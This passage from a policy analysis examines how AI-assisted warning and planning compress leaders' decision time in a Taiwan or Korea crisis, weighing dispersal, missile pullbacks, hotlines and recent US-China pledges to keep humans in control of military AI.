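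| Send American carriers to sea and bombers away from Guam | The American force | The United States is getting ready to fight |

Chinese satellites could return within half an hour, so Beijing could have seen the last three almost at once. If seeing the bombers leave had raised its estimate of the chance of American intervention from 50 to 65 per cent, the estimate would have crossed the 60 per cent threshold in the example above. That matters only if China really was about to attack Taiwan. If the exercise was a signal, the bombers' departure would more likely have led China to extend it. Alerting the crews was therefore the best first step, and moving Patriot batteries was a reasonable second one, since they cannot hit the mainland. The exercise ended after two days.

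China made the next test harder by not announcing its drills. In early November 2026, it had more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region at one point, simulating attacks on foreign forces and on cities, including Taiwan's. A Taiwanese official quoted in Khaleej Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) said the deployment was larger than China's last named exercise, in December 2025. A submarine also fired an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into mainland China.

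China described its aircraft carrier's part in the deployment as routine. Taiwanese officials saw the deployment as intimidation before two international summits, and a foreign intelligence source thought China had kept quiet to avoid a diplomatic backlash. These readings may well be right, and the number of vessels had fallen to about 70 by 13 November. But because China did not name the operation or announce an end date, officials lacked the evidence that had been most useful in May 2024. Also in November, UNIAN reports, satellite pictures showed about 279 military aircraft gathered at airfields in western China, possibly for another unannounced exercise.

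### Why leaders could afford to wait

The first reason not to be alarmed is political. In March 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed date for unification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). The year 2027 is a target for the armed forces to be ready, though it is often mistaken for a planned attack date. The Department of War thinks China's leaders remain unsure that their forces could take Taiwan while holding off the United States. On 12 November 2026 Xi urged peaceful unification in a major speech that did not mention force. A leader who can wait another year has little reason to risk an invasion for a four-minute advantage.

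Taipei and Washington would also have time to consult before most of the decisions that could widen a war, because ships need hours to cross the Strait and a blockade takes weeks to have a serious effect. China has no reason to fear that Taiwan or the United States will suddenly try to kill its leaders, the fear that drives North Korea's plans for delegation.

China can also expect to be able to retaliate after almost any attack. Its submarines carry missiles that can reach Alaska and Hawaii, and the Pentagon believes China has replaced the older ones with a longer-range type. If a war destroyed 90 per cent of its 600 or so warheads, about 60 would survive. A leader who trusts that figure can treat an unclear alarm as Petrov did. Retaliation is somewhat less certain while warheads are in storage, because an attacker could hit a few depots more easily than scattered launchers, but a crisis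 lasting weeks would give China time to move them.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the United States has used up so many weapons that it can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan. If so, Chinese leaders may think they have a temporary opening to attack. But a shortage of long-range missiles also makes the United States less able to launch a sudden campaign against the mainland, so Beijing has less to fear from waiting.

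These reasons apply mainly to the decision to start a war. Chinese doctrine calls for avoiding war where possible but seizing the initiative once war is unavoidable, and it allows pre-emptive action on the battlefield. After the first missiles, commanders on both sides would want to hit satellites, runways and launchers within hours, before the enemy could hide or use them. Taiwan can reduce that pressure on its own commanders. Stimson recommends that it stop counting on control of the air and rely more on mobile missile batteries and drones that need no runway. The crew of a battery that moved overnight can wait for a second radar report, while a fighter parked beside a known runway could be destroyed during the wait.

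## What could give leaders more time?

Faster software can leave leaders more of a missile's flight time to make a decision, but an adversary that also speeds up may cancel the gain. Governments can also extend the deadline, protect the minutes that staff save, or talk to the other side before anyone has to decide.

### Forces that can wait

A leader whose weapons and communications would survive an attack can decide after the missiles land, so their flight time no longer sets the deadline. In the earlier model of striking first, such forces raised the threshold that would justify firing first from a 60 per cent chance of attack to 92 per cent.

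Dispersal spreads aircraft and launchers over many sites, and hardening protects them with concrete or earth. A missile that scatters small bomblets could wreck a dozen fighters parked close together in the open. If each fighter had its own shelter, the attacker would need at least a dozen accurate missiles. The US Air Force practises sending small groups of aircraft to many airfields, and Taiwan's Patriot and Tien Kung batteries train to move. Every extra airfield needs fuel, ammunition, mechanics and guards. Shelters need less upkeep, but the enemy knows where they are, and the fighters inside still need a runway.

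Dispersal in a crisis can look like preparation for war. In *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last*, Stares and Sacks expect American commanders to protect their forces at the first signs of danger, before the president or allied leaders have decided whether to defend Taiwan. Chinese planners would almost surely see this as a prelude to intervention, and China might strike American bases before Washington had decided.

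Dispersing in peacetime avoids most of this problem. If a third of the bombers always operated away from Guam, Beijing would learn little from their absence in a crisis, though this would strain crews and aircraft all year. Dispersal also needs other governments' agreement. Stares and Sacks note that the United States needs Tokyo's approval to use its bases in Japan for anything except Japan's defence. China could press Japan to refuse, for example by declining to guarantee the safety of the roughly 100,000 Japanese citizens in China. If Tokyo tried to bring them home, Beijing might see that as preparation for war too.

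In Korea, the remedy would mostly help North Korea. If Kim Jong Un expected his launchers and his command links to them to survive, he would have less reason to fire early or to delegate authority to fire. But South Korea's Kill Chain exists to destroy those launchers, and its retaliation plan targets Kim himself. Seoul could reduce the pressure on him by promising not to interfere with his command links unless the North attacked. But Seoul would then give up the chance to delay a launch by jamming them, and Pyongyang might not believe the promise.

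Command links need protection as much as weapons do. Choi warns that the more a force relies on one network, the greater the risk that a strike on a single hub paralyses its command. Suppose three links connect a president to the forces, and each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. If all three run through one hub that also has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the figure falls to 44 per cent, and a fourth link raises it only to 47 per cent.

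Spare links help only if they bypass the hub. Taiwan plans to link the three services' command systems. This will make command harder to destroy if each service keeps its own radios and command posts, but easier to destroy if all three services come to depend on one data centre.

Someone must also be able to do the work when the software fails. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US military and protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Congress had not passed either by late November.

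### Moving missiles back

Stares and Sacks want the United States to seek an understanding with China about military activity around Taiwan. China would respect the median line of the Strait again, pull back its ships, fly less in Taiwan's air defence identification zone and move some of its ballistic missiles away from the coastal provinces. In return, the United States could withdraw some long-range weapons from the island chain that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines and Borneo, and stop exercises that look like practice for strikes deep inside China.

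Moving missile launchers farther from Taiwan would give leaders more time, mainly because of the hours needed to drive them back. A missile fired at Taipei from Ningde, 270 kilometres away, arrives in about 5.1 minutes. From 500 kilometres farther back, it would take about 7.8 minutes, which adds 2.7 minutes to the decision time. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would need 12.5 hours to return to Ningde, and satellites might detect it on the way.

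China's longer-range missiles could still reach Taiwan from their new positions. Beijing would also lose much of its military pressure on the island, and Stares and Sacks accept that it could well refuse. They think a refusal would at least clarify China's strategy.

### Rules for the minutes saved

Staff can also lose the time that software saves if they pass options upwards as soon as each one is ready. Commanders can protect that time by adopting a procedure before the crisis.

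Requiring a second sensor is the oldest such rule. In the earlier false-alarm example, a second alarm was strong evidence only if the two sensors made errors independently, so the rule should require separate software as well as separate sensors. Taiwan could keep one set of operators watching the Leshan radar's own display, apart from the combined picture in Huan Zhan, Taiwan's new air defence system. This would need a few more trained people and time to compare two reports for each alarm. A battery crew with two minutes has little time for this, so the rule suits decisions to retaliate or strike first better than decisions to intercept.

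Leaders could also reserve time for consultation. In the earlier Korean example, Seoul had 30.6 minutes between seeing a launcher leave its shed and the last moment to fire, and staff using AI needed 3.7 of them. If the rules reserved 15 minutes for the president and Washington, about 12 would remain. But if a satellite did not find the launcher until halfway through its drive, only 15.6 minutes would be left, too few for both the staff work and the reserved time. Officers would then want to waive the reserved time, so the rules should let only the president do so.

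The time difference makes consultation over Taiwan harder, because 2 p.m. in Taipei is 1 or 2 a.m. in Washington. Stares and Sacks propose that the United States and its allies agree beforehand on which warning signs would prompt each of them to act, and set up a standing committee to compare their assessments. Officials woken at night would then have less to argue about. The allies have nothing like NATO's regular consultations for a Taiwan crisis, partly because none of them has a formal commitment to defend the island.

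Phua's four questions about a response to a warning can help leaders decide which steps need a pause. His RSIS commentary also distinguishes five kinds of response, from internal alerts to alliance commitments. The table applies the four questions to an example of each.

| Response | Can others see it? | Can leaders reverse it? | Does it commit them? | Does it narrow their options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
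| Call staff in | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Put missile crews at their consoles | Hardly | Yes | No | No |
| Move aircraft to other airfields | Yes | Within hours | Slightly | Slightly |
| Warn the adversary in public | Yes | At a political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Promise an ally to fight | Usually | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Staff could take the steps in the first two rows at machine speed, and the remaining steps would wait for a second look. News of even quiet steps can leak, and Phua notes that consulting allies may reassure them but also convince an opponent that a coalition is forming. A phone call between two leaders is therefore safer than a public meeting of defence ministers.

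Commanders could also limit what their software recommends in a crisis. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure of any generative AI used in the assessments that inform nuclear options, because a president may otherwise not know that a language model shaped the advice. He also says it is much easier to direct advanced AI towards specific tasks than to enforce a list of prohibitions. By that reasoning, a planning tool might offer only a few steps in peacetime, such as requesting another satellite picture, alerting crews or calling the other side.

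If AI were barred from drafting plans for a first strike, staff would have to write them by hand. In the Air Force's second experiment, people took about 16 minutes to write three plans. The extra work gives leaders time to reconsider a mistaken strike, but it also delays a justified one. As far as is publicly known, such limits are still only proposals in both theatres.

### When delay loses the battle

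Many officers would object that an army that pauses will lose to one that doesn't. Annett argues that acting at AI's tempo brings more advantage than waiting for international norms to develop. She wants commanders to exercise "human authority at machine speed", with people involved closely in some decisions and less closely in others.

Annett distinguishes three positions a person can have relative to a machine. Someone "in the loop" approves each action, which suits decisions that commit a country or could escalate a war. Someone "on the loop" lets the machine act first but supervises it and can intervene. Someone "near the loop" shapes the machine's goals and thresholds. People can do much of this last kind of work months before a crisis, when they have plenty of time to think, but they cannot know then what a radar will show during the crisis.

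Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what people already know. Suppose analysts find a launcher on a road and can spend ten minutes checking it. Such a check would identify half of the launchers that are not about to attack, but one in five of those that are would escape in the meantime.

| | Before a war | During a war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the launcher is about to attack | 30% | 95% |
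| Chance that the check prevents a mistaken strike | 35% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the check lets an attacker escape | 6% | 19% |

Before a war, the check is worthwhile unless letting an attacker escape is almost six times as bad as striking by mistake. In Korea, so large a difference seems unlikely because either error could lead to a nuclear explosion. During a war, the check is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike is nearly eight times as bad as an escape. That is unlikely for a conventional launcher but quite possible for one that may carry a nuclear warhead.

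The objection is therefore strongest for decisions made after fighting has begun and weakest for the decision that would start it. If one network serves both kinds of decision, officers need to know which rules apply when the situation shifts between them.

### Hotlines

The two Koreas have had no working direct lines since April 2023, when North Korea stopped answering the South's calls. On 23 October 2026 Seoul proposed military talks on restoring the lines, preventing accidental clashes and agreeing on where the border runs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely*. They would be the first formal talks between the two militaries since 2018, but most observers expected the North to refuse. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, later urged both sides to resume communication, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's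 *UN urges inter-Korean hotline revival as DMZ tensions grow*.

Even when the lines worked, the two sides used them mainly for routine calls. After they restored contact in 2021, they spoke at nine in the morning and four in the afternoon, according to Kommersant's *Сеул добивается разрядки в отношениях с Пхеньяном после взрывов на границе* (2026). A question that arose just after the afternoon call could wait 17 hours unless someone called outside the schedule. The American-led United Nations Command has its own telephone line to the North at the border village of Panmunjom. The North used it in October 2024 to announce that it would soon fortify the border, but it is harder to explain why launchers are moving than to give notice of construction.

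China and the United States have several communication channels but a poor record of using them in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a secure call between the defence chiefs. Beijing had suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. They have rarely used it since.

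Contacts between the American and Chinese militaries improved in 2026. The American commander in the Pacific and the Chinese general responsible for operations near Taiwan met in Canada in late August, the first meeting at that level in two years. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). A working group on the subject met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November. Later that month, naval officers met in Shanghai to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

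The memorandum was still unsigned in mid-November. Kommersant's *SCMP*, summarising the South China Morning Post, said that Beijing was keen but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. Experts told the Post that existing channels suit collisions and similar incidents but would not be enough for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. According to United Daily News' *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄* (2026), China's announcement did not make clear whether the memorandum would create a new hotline or define which events should trigger a call. In the newspaper's view, the real test was whether commanders would have authority to use the channel during an encounter near Taiwan.

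Taiwan and China opened a hotline between two civilian agencies at the end of 2015. Beijing suspended official contact in June 2016, after President Tsai Ing-wen took office, and has refused to deal with her government or President Lai's. Taipei would probably have to pass an urgent message through Washington, which would add a step.

Even if someone answers a hotline call, it takes too long once a missile is in the air. If it takes three minutes to bring two senior officers to the phone, and interpretation doubles a two-minute explanation to four, the explanation ends after seven minutes. A missile from Ningde lands in about five. Hotlines can give leaders more time only before a launch, for example when one side sees launchers leave their sheds and asks why. Choi warns that faster AI-enabled decisions also shorten the time for such talks.

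When one government calls another to ask about its launchers, the answer is more useful if it includes something the caller can check, such as when the launchers will return. A government planning an attack would also claim that its launchers were only exercising. China and the United States signed a memorandum in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities, but China made no public announcement of its large drills around Taiwan in November 2026.

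### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's official summary made a similar point. Shanahan welcomes the statement but notes that it is not binding. It covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems, intelligence reports and conventional networks through which AI could affect that decision.

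The Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 concerned AI more generally. The two governments set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose.

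Such a channel could help if software misidentified an aircraft and one side needed to explain a mistaken shot. It would not slow either military. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quoted Trump saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to Jang, a South Korean intelligence specialist, Trump had rejected international controls on AI at the United Nations two days before the summit began.

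The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the understanding in several ways. In one version, people would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would rule out the automatic mode of a Patriot battery. In another, no "major military operation" would begin without a person, which would change little because no government is known to let software start a war.

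VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included the understanding. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported only that Xi wanted AI in general to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

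On the same day, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers. It would leave out Taiwan and both Koreas.

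The wider diplomatic effort is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding blueprint that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

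American policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement in the use of force. An officer can exercise that judgement when setting the rules for a battery or deciding to switch on its automatic mode, without approving each shot. At the end of September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drones.

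### Why human control does not add minutes

Requiring a person to decide determines who gives the order but does not delay the missile. In the earlier Korean example, a missile on a flattened path landed before a president's order could take effect, so a defence that needed the president's approval would fail.

Requiring human approval also doesn't set a minimum time for it, so a general who approves a strike after ten seconds has obeyed the rule as fully as one who takes ten minutes. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority, Shanahan reports. These aims are compatible, but pursuing both could leave the person in charge with less time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear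 limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

A rule requiring human control over nuclear launches still has value. If Beijing believes that no American machine can launch a nuclear weapon by itself, it has one less reason to fear an accidental attack, and its own leaders may be more willing to wait. But the rule would give leaders more time only if it also set a minimum time for decisions that could start a war.

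### Why speed limits are hard to verify

If both sides agreed to wait at least ten minutes after an AI recommendation before any first strike, neither could easily verify that the other was complying. Like the confidence threshold in warning software, the limit might be a single number that someone could change unseen. An inspector who saw the right number on Monday would not know whether it had changed by Tuesday, and could not rule out a second copy of the program without the limit. Records of past decisions would not show whether a force would keep to the limit in a war, because it could follow the rule in every peacetime exercise and then drop it.

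Neither side would want to admit such inspectors anyway. To confirm how the software behaves, the inspectors would need to see its code, its data and the thresholds at which it raises an alarm, and an adversary could use this information to deceive the software. Both sides would also be under the most pressure to cheat during a crisis, which is when the agreement was meant to slow them down.

Limits on where weapons are and how ready they are would be easier to check. If China moved its launchers 500 kilometres inland, an American satellite passing over the route every two hours would have about six chances to spot them returning to the coast, though cloud or darkness could block its view on some passes. Storing warheads away from missiles, as China is thought to do with most of its own, also creates a delay that nobody can remove by changing a setting. Observers may see trucks carrying warheads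 to the launchers, but they cannot easily confirm that a closed launcher is empty.
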